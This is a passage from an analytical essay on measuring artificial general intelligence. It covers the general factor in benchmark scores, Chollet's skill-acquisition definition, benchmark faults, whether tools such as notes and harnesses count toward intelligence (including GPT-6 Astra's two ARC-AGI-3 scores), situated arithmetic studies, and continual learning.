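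An ordinary benchmark does the same thing on a much smaller scale. Its makers replace E with a few hundred or a few thousand questions, and the weights 2^(−K(μ)) with ones they choose by hand, such as ten points for each of ten abilities. *The Relativity of AGI* concludes that such a total describes performance on one distribution of tasks, and that every notion of AGI depends on such a distribution. It also offers a proof that arbitrarily small changes to the distribution can stop a system from qualifying as AGI.

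That result is a bigger problem for thresholds than for averages. Suppose an examiner scores each task from 0 to 1 and replaces 1% of the tasks with others. A system's average cannot change by more than 0.01, but a system that was just above the threshold may now fail.

Υ is a continuous scale with no pass mark, and Legg and Hutter say they don't know where a person would fall on it. They suggest that people might not do much better than some learning algorithms, because so much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory information.

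### Scores that rise together

People who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. Charles Spearman first reported it in 1904. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports that the correlation between two such tests averages about 0.45 to 0.50 in people, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The choice of tests also makes little difference to the general factor derived from them. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites a study in which the general factors from several independently constructed test batteries correlated at more than 0.95.

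To look for a similar pattern in AI, researchers treat models as the people taking the tests. Each model becomes a point in a space with one axis for each benchmark. The first principal component is the direction in which this cloud of points is most spread out, and the larger its share of the total variance, the closer the cloud is to a straight line. If k tests all correlate with one another at r, the share is

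(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k.

If five tests all correlate with each other at 0.71, the first principal component explains (1 + 4 × 0.71) / 5, or 77%, of the variance in scores. It would still explain 20% if the tests were uncorrelated, so a high percentage from a short battery is slightly weaker evidence of a general ability than it seems.

Ilić and Gignac analyzed the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning, after removing thousands of near-duplicate models. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73. A general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% usually found in people. They estimated this factor using a model that also included a narrower factor for knowledge and reading, rather than by taking a principal component. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive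 Abilities* (2026) later analyzed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found one factor that accounted for 75% of the variance.

This looks like stronger evidence for a general ability in language models than there is for one in people, but the tests were more alike than those in a human battery. None of the 12 involved spatial ability, for example, so Ilić and Gignac decided not to call their factor artificial general intelligence. They had also expected the tests to separate into four abilities taken from the theory of human intelligence that Hendrycks and colleagues later used. The four-ability model failed because it produced negative variances, which are impossible. This suggests that language models' abilities aren't organised in quite the way human abilities are.

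Krakauer studied how the pattern changed over time, using scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. However, 58% of the scores were missing. Only 19 models had scores on all five of his core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. Among those 19, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance.

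Much of that was due to progress over time. Later models are better than earlier ones at nearly everything, so scores would correlate even if the abilities behind them were unrelated. Spelling and long jump scores would correlate for the same reason among children aged four to fourteen, because older children tend to do better at both. To remove this effect, Krakauer predicted each score from the model's release date and analysed only how far the model was above or below the prediction. The first component's share fell to 77%, which is the more useful figure and still high.

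He also compared models from the same period. The share was 92% among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven released in the following six months. He attributes the fall to specialisation. In the first period every company was training larger models on more data, but in the second they began to diverge, with some models built for programming and others for long chains of reasoning.

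Seven models per period is very few for a claim about a whole industry. To test his factors, Krakauer shuffled the scores on each benchmark 10,000 times, which destroys any real correlation, and checked whether the real data gave a larger component than the shuffled data. The first component passed in both periods. This shows that each period had a general factor, but not that the fall from 92% to 77% is real. Rising scores could also explain the fall. The average score rose from 59% to 80% between the periods, and when models cluster near the top of a test, chance accounts for more of the difference between them. Correlations can then weaken without any change in how abilities are related.

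The evidence that general ability is splitting in two is weaker still. Krakauer finds signs of a second factor that separates deep reasoning from broad recall in his most recent period, but he has only four models from that period, too few for the shuffling test. No second factor passed the test in the analyses where he could apply it. He also reports that the general factor "rotated", meaning that the first component began to weight the benchmarks differently, and he links this change to models' growing use of tools. The largest rotation was only 6.4 degrees, small enough that the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.99. It came when he added one model, DeepSeek V3, and removing that model from the full set turned the component by 5.6 degrees.

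Krakauer also argues that, beneath the general factor, strength in one skill comes at the expense of another. After he removed the first component, seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks correlated negatively, and the average correlation was −0.24. But removing the component more or less guarantees a negative average, so the average is not evidence of a trade-off. The remaining scores show how well a model did on each test relative to its own overall level, and a model cannot be above its own level on everything. With five equally weighted tests and equal variation left in each, the average correlation has to be −0.25. The pairings may still be informative (mathematics went with science, and arithmetic with programming).

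*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) argues that the general factor is largely a proxy for model size. Bigger models do better on almost every benchmark, so if an analysis leaves out size, its effect looks like a general ability. When Kearns included size in the statistical model, the single dominant factor disappeared, and the abilities that remained predicted scores on new benchmarks better than a rival method did.

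Model size probably doesn't fully explain the general factor. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) correlated with the general factor at 0.54, which accounts for less than a third of the variation. But parameters are only one part of scale, which also includes the amount of training data and computing power. An ability is also still real when its cause is known. If larger models really are better at everything, they have something that deserves to be called general ability. Kearns does, however, undermine the inference from correlated scores to a single mental capacity like the one some psychologists think lies behind human test results.

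Even a real general factor would not settle the argument about AGI, because it describes differences between models. If no model could remember anything from one conversation to the next, they would all score 0 on a memory test. A test on which every model gets the same score cannot correlate with anything, so it would drop out of the analysis. The models could then show a nearly perfect general factor while all lacking an ability that every healthy adult has. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored 0 for memory storage under the ten-ability definition, so this example is close to the real situation in 2025.

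The choice of tests matters even when there is a strong factor. When Krakauer added a harder test of general knowledge, its correlation with the programming benchmark was only 0.04, though few models had scores on both. Ranking models by programming could therefore produce a quite different order from ranking them by difficult factual questions.

### Skill that developers can buy

The strongest objection to inferring intelligence from test scores applies even when the scores are accurate. Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that developers can "buy" almost any level of skill for a system by building in knowledge of the task or supplying enough training data. A high score may therefore reflect that knowledge or data rather than intelligence.

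His simplest example is a program that stores situations from a video game along with a good response to each. When a new situation comes up, it finds the most similar one in its memory and copies the response. With enough stored examples, it could play any one game well, but nobody would expect it to cope with a different game. OpenAI Five, a system that beat top human players at Dota 2, learned from 45,000 years' worth of play. Within days of its public release, ordinary players found strategies that reliably defeated it. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

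Chollet says that chess skill is good evidence of intelligence in a person because nobody is born knowing chess. Anyone who plays it well must have learned it, using general abilities that would also have helped them learn other things. The same skill is poor evidence of intelligence in a machine whose developers set out to build a chess player. Chollet therefore applies different standards to people and machines, since they can reach the same score in different ways. This conflicts with the principle in Chen and colleagues' *Nature* commentary that we should judge machines by the standard we apply to one another.

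Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency of learning. This is roughly how much skill a system gains on unfamiliar tasks, allowing for their difficulty, relative to the built-in knowledge and experience it needed. If two trainee accountants start with the same knowledge and get the same mark in tax law, one after a week of study and the other after a year, the first has shown more intelligence on this definition. Legg and Hutter's formula has no term for what an agent's developers put into it beforehand.

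Chen and colleagues used their two chess masters to argue that speed of learning doesn't matter. They are right if the only aim is to play chess. But an employer who wants to know how the two trainees will handle next year's tax reform has good reason to care how quickly they learned this year's rules. Chollet's definition seems better for predicting performance on tasks that nobody has thought of yet.

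General ability also has no natural threshold. Chollet denies that general intelligence is something a system either has or lacks, and he doesn't think human intelligence is general in an absolute sense. He compares it to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and climb well, so fitness is a real and fairly general trait, but even a very fit person couldn't survive on Venus. Human thinking has similar limits. People are good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but at finding the longest route they do worse than one of the simplest possible rules.

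Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1, to measure skill acquisition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles are meant to require only basic knowledge that people have from birth or soon after, so that education or a large memory gives little advantage.

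Developers eventually beat the first version by using much more computing power. Chollet's group responded with ARC-AGI-2, which was meant to resist that approach but stay easy for people. Aguilera Briones reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of its private puzzles. The group has since moved on to ARC-AGI-3.

The success of AI systems on ARC-AGI-1 showed that at least one of two claims by Chollet was wrong. In 2019 he described the deep-learning models of the day as conceptually similar to the program that copies the nearest stored example. He also argued that ARC could measure a human-like form of general intelligence. If ARC does measure this, the systems that beat it had acquired some of that intelligence and were no longer like the copying program. Otherwise, ARC is another test on which developers can get a high score without making their systems more generally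 intelligent.

His definition holds either way, and the 2019 paper already outlines an answer. Intelligence lies in the process of acquiring skills, he wrote, so skill at a particular task can't demonstrate it unless the task is to acquire new skills across a broad range. On this view, people who accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts whenever a machine succeeds are confusing the process with its product. He also allowed that methods based on deep learning might one day generalise more strongly, but said that a high score alone would not prove it. Researchers would also have to measure how much prior knowledge and data the system had used.

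This answer is consistent, but it could make the claim impossible to refute. If critics can always explain a machine's success on a puzzle set by its training data or built-in knowledge, no result will ever count in the machine's favour. Chollet can avoid this only by saying in advance how much of each a system may use, and then accepting the outcome. That is difficult with commercial models, because outsiders usually don't know what was in the training data.

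*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of attempts on the puzzles, finds that systems with similar accuracy differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand, and takes this as support for Chollet. The finding supports him in one respect, since accuracy alone clearly leaves out something important. But the survey compares accuracy with cost, while his definition concerns how much knowledge and experience a system needs to learn. A system could be cheap to run because its developers had already spent heavily on training it on similar puzzles.

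Aguilera Briones also worries that ARC may measure aptitude for one kind of abstract puzzle and little else. Chollet's own argument about chess makes this worry hard to dismiss, because people who can solve such puzzles tend to have many other abilities, but the same may not be true of machines.

### Faulty benchmarks

Benchmarks often fail to measure even skill at the tasks they contain, and Kearns says that some researchers now speak of an "evaluation crisis". The most familiar fault is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data include the benchmark's questions, so that the model can recall answers without working them out. The model's developers may not know this has happened, but small changes to a question can reveal it. Kearns cites research in which changing only the names in arithmetic problems drastically altered models' scores, though this change would not affect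 a person who understood the arithmetic.

Some questions also have the wrong answer in the marking key. If the key is wrong for 8% of the questions, a system that answers everything correctly will score only about 92%, and one that scores 97% has probably memorised some of the errors. Wrong answers in the key may explain why scores on some benchmarks seem to level off below 100%. Krakauer fitted growth curves to the best scores over time and estimated a ceiling of 94% for the general-knowledge benchmark and 92% for graduate science. However, the same method gave the programming benchmark a ceiling of 104%, which is impossible, so these estimates are too imprecise to show how many questions are faulty.

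Once the best models all score above 90% on a benchmark, it is saturated and can no longer separate them. On a 200-question test, a score of 93% has a margin of error of nearly two points in either direction, so a one-point lead over a rival could easily be due to chance. Evaluators replace saturated benchmarks with harder ones, often within months, so a forecaster who wants a long trend has to join results from different tests.

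Kearns hopes that using many benchmarks will solve some of these problems, because the errors in one will tend to cancel those in another. This should work for mistakes in the answer keys, which are unlikely to favour the same model each time. It won't work as well for contamination, because a developer whose training data include one benchmark's questions has probably included others too, and those errors all favour that developer's models.

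These faults affect thresholds more than rankings. Errors in an answer key lower the score of every model that has not seen the key by about the same amount, so the order stays the same, but a model good enough to pass a 95% threshold may fall short of it. Contamination can change the order when it affects some models more than others, and saturation makes the top models hard to rank. Still, the order is fairly stable across a wide range of models and tests. Ilić and Gignac estimate that 94% of the variation in total scores across their 12 tests reflects the general factor, so the totals are a reliable guide to which models are better overall at tasks of that kind.

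Krakauer's scale ranks models against each other and doesn't set a threshold for AGI. He converts each model's position on the first component into a score from 0 to 100. An early open model, Llama 2, gets 0, GPT-4 gets 58, and OpenAI's o1-preview gets 100. But 0 and 100 are the weakest and strongest of the 19 models, so adding a stronger one would lower the scores of GPT-4 and o1-preview. To mark the level of an educated adult on this scale, someone would have to give educated adults the same tests and explain why matching them on five written tests should count as matching them in general.

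## Whether tools count as part of the intelligence being measured

Even if someone gave educated adults and AI models the same tests, they would still have to decide which tools each group could use. The tests behind Krakauer's general factor were designed for models working without tools, but companies now sell models that can search the web, run code and keep notes. A model that passes only with these tools might have the ability being tested, or it might be using them to make up for lacking that ability. Philosophers were debating the same question about people long before language models could use search engines.

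### Otto's notebook

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) gives the best-known argument for counting tools as part of a mind. The two philosophers describe a person judging whether shapes on a screen would fit into a socket. She can rotate a shape in her head or press a button that rotates it on the screen. In a futuristic version, an implant in her brain rotates it as fast as the button does. Clark and Chalmers think the implant would clearly be part of her thinking. The button rotates the shape just as the implant does, so they see no good reason to treat it differently because it is outside her skull.

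Players of the computer game Tetris can rotate a piece in their heads or by pressing a button. Clark and Chalmers cite an estimate that a 90-degree turn takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the head and about 300 with the button, including the time to select the button. Players often press it to find out whether a piece will fit, so pressing it helps them think as well as move the piece.

Clark and Chalmers conclude from such cases that something outside the head is part of the thinking when it does a job that we would readily call thinking if it happened inside the head. Philosophers now call this rule the parity principle.

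Their most famous example extends the argument from thinking to belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes what he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address, and walks to 53rd Street. We say Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers say Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

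Clark and Chalmers reject the possible objection that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook. They argue that it adds a needless step to the explanation of everything he does, since nobody explains Inga's walk by saying that she believed the address was in her memory. They also imagine a twin who is physically identical to Otto but whose notebook lists the museum on 51st Street. The twin walks to 51st Street, and only the notebook explains the difference.

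Not every object that someone uses becomes part of her mind. Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's case:

- He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He accepts what he finds there automatically.
- He wrote it down because he had accepted it earlier.

Clark and Chalmers are less sure that the last condition is necessary. A guidebook that Otto opened once would not qualify, and they expected the internet of 1998 to fail several of the conditions for most people.

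They also consider the objection that a person's real mind is what she can take anywhere, without props. They answer that reliability is what matters. An engineer who always has a slide rule on his belt can rely on it about as much as on his brain, which is also unreliable when he is asleep or drunk.

Clark and Chalmers argue that we ought to use the word "belief" in this wider sense, whether or not people ordinarily do, because it groups together things that explain behaviour in the same way. Someone who prefers the narrower sense would therefore have to show that the difference between Otto and Inga helps explain something.

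### The pencil and the mathematician

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse supporters of the extended mind of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which is to infer that a thing is part of a mind because it interacts closely with one. They open with a joke about the fallacy, in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. The nerve cells that make a muscle contract are tightly coupled to the muscle, but they aren't part of it. Someone could carry a rock everywhere, use it often and trust it completely, and the rock still wouldn't be part of her memory.

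This objection defeats any argument from close interaction alone. But the argument about Otto also has the premise that his notebook does the job of a memory, which a rock doesn't do because it holds no addresses. Zed Adams and Maher's *Cognitive Spread* denies that the main argument for the extended mind commits the fallacy, and Piredda's *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* (2017) also defends the extended mind against the charge. Clark's reply, *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, attributes much of the dispute to misunderstanding.

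Adams and Aizawa's more serious challenge is to say what makes a process cognitive, and they propose two conditions. First, the process must involve states whose meaning doesn't come from a convention. The words "53rd Street" in Otto's notebook get their meaning from a convention among English speakers, but nobody can simply decide what some of Inga's neurons will stand for. Second, the process must work the way cognitive processes do. A DVD player processes information but can't recognise a face, and they think the evidence shows that brains handle information differently from tools.

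Against the first condition, Clark argues that people can reason with a mental picture of overlapping circles, and that convention determines what the overlap means. Adams and Aizawa reply that the convention explains how circles on paper got their meaning. A person may need to learn the convention before she can form the mental picture, but something else may give the picture its meaning now. Against the second condition, Clark suggests that a general science of storing and retrieving information might one day cover both notebooks and brains. Adams and Aizawa reply that this is only a possibility, and that even then brains could still differ from notebooks in the ways that matter.

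Adams and Aizawa give good reasons to doubt that Otto's notebook works like Inga's memory. They are less successful at showing that it must work that way to count as cognitive, since they concede that psychology has no established theory of what counts as cognitive. Their conditions are also hard to apply to AI, because an assessor would first have to find out whether a language model's internal states have any meaning of their own. And if a notebook fails because it doesn't process information as a brain does, the model may fail for the same reason.

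Adams and Maher suggest a different condition, that the system as a whole must take responsibility for what it represents. An accountant who signs a tax return answers for the figures, including those her software produced, and is expected to notice when one looks wrong. An assessor could test for something similar in AI by planting an error in a model's notes and seeing whether the model corrects it.

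An exam board can decide whether to allow calculators without deciding whether a calculator is part of a candidate's mind. It should consider whether the candidate will have one when somebody relies on her mark. The conditions in Clark and Chalmers help with this, because someone who always has a tool available and consults it whenever it is relevant will probably still have it at work.

### A literate person without a pen

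Krakauer thinks testing a tool-using model without its tools makes little sense. He compares it to measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding her to write. He would also let people use their characteristic tools in comparisons of human and AI reasoning. He says the human brain has changed little in the past 50,000 years, and that people's abilities grew because they accumulated notation, writing and institutions. He concludes that intelligence belongs to the individual and the tools together.

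The comparison holds in at least one respect. Someone who learned long division on paper may do worse at dividing in her head than someone who never had paper and learned other methods. Her result would partly reflect her training and might badly underestimate her ability. A model trained to use notes could be in the same position if tested without them.

But Krakauer's comparison doesn't fully support his conclusion. If two accountants use the same software and one finds an error that the other misses, their employer will attribute the difference to the accountants. She may also want to know how each would manage when the software is down. People normally work with tools, which is a reason to test them with tools, but it doesn't follow that there is nothing to measure without the tools.

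Hendrycks and colleagues have the opposite worry, that a model can pass a general test through "compensatory strategies", using a strength to get around something it lacks. Their main examples are the capability contortions mentioned earlier, which use a very long context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) in place of long-term memory, or external search in place of accurate recall. In their view, both hide the model's lack of memory.

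GPT-5's long context window raises its score for reading comprehension but not for memory. GPT-4 lost a point for reading comprehension partly because its small window limited its ability to read long documents, and GPT-5 earned that point.

For Krakauer, Otto and his notebook together remember where the museum is. For Hendrycks and colleagues, Otto would be a man with a failing memory who copes well. Both descriptions are consistent with his reaching 53rd Street, so the example can't decide between them. Cases where a notebook might not work as well as a memory would distinguish them.

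One such case is when nothing prompts the user to look. If a friend mentions that she is going to 53rd Street, Inga may suddenly remember the exhibition, but Otto has to think of opening his notebook. Hendrycks and colleagues include a similar task in their memory tests, which is to apply a user's preferences and corrections "consistently and unprompted over time". A model that can find any instruction when asked, but doesn't realise that one applies, would fail this task.

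A long project can also produce more text than fits in a model's context window, the amount it can take in at once. If a project produces 50,000 characters of messages and documents each working day, a window of 175,000 characters is full halfway through the fourth day. After four weeks the record is a million characters long, and less than a fifth of it fits. A larger window postpones the problem. Summaries or searchable files may solve it, but whoever writes a summary in the first week has to guess which details will matter in the fourth.

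This makes part of the disagreement testable. Researchers could test a model with external memory on tasks that take people an hour, a day and a month, and see whether it falls further behind people as the tasks get longer. If it kept up, the claim that it lacks memory would be about how the system works inside and would matter little to an employer. If it fell behind, its success on the short tasks would have been a poor guide to what it could do, as Hendrycks and colleagues suspect.

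### Giving GPT-5 credit for its tools

GPT-5's published profile can be used to estimate how much counting tools would change its score. The hypothetical re-scoring below assumes that the tools work perfectly and isn't based on new tests. Full credit for external memory raises GPT-5's memory storage score from 0 to 10, and full credit for search restores the 4 points the model lost for inventing facts. The last column shows the geometric mean, which drops sharply when any score is very low.

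| What counts | Total score | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 as published | 57% | 0% |
| With external memory | 67% | 61% |
| With external memory and search | 71% | 65% |

Counting tools changes the ordinary total by at most 14 points. It changes the geometric mean much more, because external memory removes the only zero in the profile. People who think that one severe weakness undermines everything else therefore have more reason to care whether external memory counts as part of the intelligence being measured.

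Neither tool would make GPT-5 an AGI under the ten-ability definition. Even with both, it would still be 29 points short.

Full credit for memory is also generous. Of its 10 points, 3 are for the gist of stories and events, 3 for exact recall and 4 for associations, such as connecting a face with a name. Written notes should help most with gist and exact recall. With all 6 of those points and none for associations, the total would be 63%.

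The case for counting notes as part of a model's intelligence is stronger than the case for counting search. Notes that a model wrote itself and always consults are a lot like Otto's notebook. Strangers wrote most of what a web search finds, and a sensible user checks it before believing it, so search doesn't meet the condition that information be accepted automatically. Search also can't prevent every invented answer. One example question asks for the strategy that won Napoleon his South African campaign, which never took place. Searching helps only if the model finds no record of the campaign and concludes that it didn't happen.

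### One model with two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The first section reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra, and the gap between them is a larger and better-documented effect of the same kind. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded, describes both tests.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore to find out what each action does, work out the rules, infer the goal from occasional rewards, and then plan how to reach it. Scores depend on how many actions the player needs compared with people. To set the human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level.

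ARC Prize says that humans can solve every environment, but this doesn't mean that a typical person would score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. (The scores for Astra come from a different set, to which the public has no access.)

The two harnesses differ mainly in what Astra can keep from one move to the next. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, a model keeps only the visible notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and shortens long conversations (compaction) so that the model can continue from earlier work.

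| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different levels of reasoning effort, but the gap is large at every level. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the standard harness with maximum effort. The 99.9% run, which used the adapter, also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000 for the 62.7% run. Where Astra solved the same game at the same reasoning level in both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens, the small units of text that models process.

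With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even when AI could finish the games.

ARC Prize compares models by their standard scores because every model gets the same minimal interface. The interface supplies all the information needed to solve each game, and the foundation believes that a future AGI should be able to succeed with it. A custom harness may also contain much of the solution. The Decoder reports that, with a hand-designed harness, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar environment but 0% on an unfamiliar one. A high score with such a harness may mostly reflect the intelligence of its designers.

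That worry applies much less to the settings in OpenAI's adapter, because they are general features of its service and contain no strategy for particular games. According to the technology blog Noqta, Chollet rules out harnesses made to solve the benchmark but allows general settings that are open to all customers.

OpenAI had argued for these settings in July 2026, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. Its staff looked at the attempts and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and sells them that way. When it turned on retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced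 about a sixth as much output.

There is strong evidence that the standard harness lowers the scores of OpenAI's models. OpenAI ran that experiment itself and gains from higher scores, but ARC Prize later tested Astra with both harnesses on games that are not public and found an even larger gap in percentage points.

The standard score is still the better figure for comparing progress between models, as long as both scores come from the standard harness. Some reports compare Astra's 99.9%, which used the adapter, with Sol's 7.8%, which used the standard harness. In the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a very large improvement. The adapter score is the relevant one for a customer who wants to know what Astra can do with OpenAI's own settings.

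The adapter also seems fairer for comparing Astra with people. The human testers could remember what they had been thinking one move earlier, and preserved reasoning lets Astra do the same. A sceptic could reply that a really general intelligence would write good enough notes to manage without preserved reasoning. That may be true, but ARC Prize's human results can't support it, because the testers didn't have to play without remembering their earlier thoughts.

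The adapter's success is weaker evidence against Hendrycks and colleagues. ARC Prize's testers attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session, or one every ten minutes. Astra's near-perfect score shows that OpenAI's substitute for memory works very well on problems of that length, but not whether it would work for someone who had to remember a client's instructions from three weeks ago.

### The same tools on both sides

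ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run its own programs. For a maze game, Astra wrote programs to find routes, to handle combat and moving guards, and to check its predictions against what happened. The human testers could not run code and had no scratch pad. ARC Prize therefore says that these results describe the model and its tools together, under different conditions from the human tests.

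A fair comparison between humans and machines requires giving both the same tools, whether or not tools are part of the mind. Krakauer accepts this when he asks for people to be tested with their characteristic tools. ARC Prize similarly tries to follow the same testing procedure for every test-taker, human or AI. It leaves extra tools off by default and promises to declare any it allows.

Suppose an accountant scores 60 on a test without software and 85 with it, while a model scores 70 without and 80 with it. The model is 10 points ahead when neither uses software and 5 points behind when both do. An examiner who compares the model using software with the accountant working alone will report a 20-point lead for the model. That is larger than its lead in either fair comparison, and it hides the accountant's advantage when both use software.

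When people and a model are tested with the same tools, the human group should consist of people who already use those tools, because someone who first sees a programming tool on the day of the test will get little out of it. The examiner also has to account for what each side has without being given it, such as memory. People can remember things from one move to the next and from one week to the next, while a model may have only what its harness preserves.

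## Capability measured in ongoing work with shared context

Even with the same tools, people can perform very differently on the same task in different places. In a 1985 study, three psychologists tested children who sold food on the streets of Recife, Brazil. The children worked out prices and change in their heads all day and rarely made mistakes. When the researchers gave them the same kind of sums with paper and a pencil, the children got many wrong.

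### Arithmetic in the market and on paper

Carraher, Carraher and Schliemann (1985), in *Mathematics in the streets and in schools*, tested four boys and a girl aged 9 to 15, with one to eight years of schooling. An interviewer posed as a customer, asked what various purchases would cost, and sometimes bought something. Within a week, the same interviewer gave them a formal test using the same numbers and operations. The children answered 63 questions in the market and 99 on the formal test.

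The children got 98.2% of the market questions right. On the formal test, they got 73.7% of the word problems right, but only 36.8% of the sums without a story. One child sold coconuts at 35 cruzeiros each. When the customer asked for four, the child started from the price of three, 105, and added another 35 to get 140. On paper, the same child worked out 35 × 4 as 200 by adding the carried 2 to the 3 before multiplying instead of afterwards.

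The sample was only five children, but each child took both tests, so the gap can't be due to comparing bright children with slow ones. The order of the tests should, if anything, have narrowed the gap, since the children had already practised on similar questions when they sat the formal test. Children who were bad at prices may not have lasted long as sellers, which could explain the high market score but not why the same children did so badly on paper.

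The anthropologist Jean Lave reported a similar gap among adults in California in her 1988 book *Cognition in Practice*. According to You On AI Encyclopedia's *The Adult Math Project*, she studied 35 shoppers in Orange County, who got 98% of their calculations right in the supermarket and 59% on paper. Her team followed people round the shop and paid particular attention to how they chose the better buy between two similar items.

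The supermarket figure is harder to interpret than the one from Recife because shoppers decide which sums to do. They can give up on an awkward one and take the smaller jar because it fits in the cupboard, whereas someone sitting a test has to attempt every question. In Recife the "customer" chose the questions, so the children couldn't avoid the hard ones.

Lave (1999) concludes that mathematical activity takes different forms in different situations, and treats thinking as a relation between a mind at work and the world it works in. The scores alone show only that performance depends on the setting, which would also happen if each child had a single general ability but had practised one method thousands of times more than the other.

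A much larger study in India gives some support to both views. The economist Esther Duflo's field staff posed as shoppers and bought odd quantities from more than 1,400 child sellers in Delhi and Kolkata. In an example from The Hechinger Report, they asked for 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15, and most of the sellers correctly asked for 37 rupees. *The Untapped Math Skills of Working Children in India* reports that many could also price goods they did not sell, so they had learned more than a list of familiar prices. But they struggled with the abstract sums that schools teach.

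Schoolchildren who had never worked in a market did better than the sellers on simple abstract problems, but only 1% of them could solve an applied market problem that more than a third of the working children solved.

These schoolchildren are a closer parallel to AI than the street sellers are. Critics of AI models think the models do worse at work than their test scores suggest, whereas the sellers did better. The human studies show that a score from one setting can mislead in either direction, but they don't show that the schoolchildren were unable to learn market arithmetic. Most of them would probably have learned it after a few weeks at a stall, and some critics of today's AI think a language model can't learn in this way.

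### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, wrote that "the reason humans are so useful is not mainly their raw intelligence." He argued that employees are useful because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they practise. In his view, a language model may start out better than the average person at a task, but it will be no better after six months. Patel concluded that such models could do many parts of office jobs but could not hold those jobs.

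Researchers call the missing ability continual learning. A model's knowledge is in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and these normally stay fixed once customers are using it. Developers can't just keep training the model on each day's work because, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, adjusting the weights for something new tends to overwrite what the model already knew. This effect is called catastrophic forgetting. People forget more gradually, perhaps because the brain first stores new memories in a separate structure, the hippocampus, and the rest of the cortex then absorbs them slowly.

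Patel had spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to help produce his podcast. They were mediocre at tidying transcripts and choosing clips, which surprised him because these were short, self-contained language tasks. When he wrote an essay with a model, the first few paragraphs it produced were bad, but it began to make good suggestions after he rewrote some of them. This improvement did not carry over to the next session.

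Users can write instructions for the next session, but Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written notes to the next. No student would ever learn to play. The comparison is a little unfair, because playing an instrument is a physical skill, which is unusually hard to put into words. An accountant who takes over a client from a colleague can learn a lot from good notes. Patel has a better example from programming, where notes ought to work well. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, sometimes undid an improvement he had made with it, because its summary of the session had left out the reason for the change.

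Patel's claim applied to the models of the time as well as to future ones. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had told him that office work would probably be automated within five years even if AI progress stopped, because companies could collect training data for each task. Patel thought less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear in that case.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with much of this but doubted that learning was usually the bottleneck. In mid-2025, models working alone on software could not match people who had three hours. Greenblatt thought the models failed because they were confused or bad at carrying out plans, which is a more basic problem than failing to improve over months. He also thought that a little extra training would probably fix the models' failures on Patel's podcast tasks, but that nobody had turned this into a convenient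 product.

Greenblatt also pointed out that many people count speed of learning on the job as part of intelligence, while Patel contrasts the two. If those people are right, Patel has described a gap in the models' intelligence, and his argument is close to Chollet's definition. Chen and colleagues would say that the models are intelligent but slow to learn.

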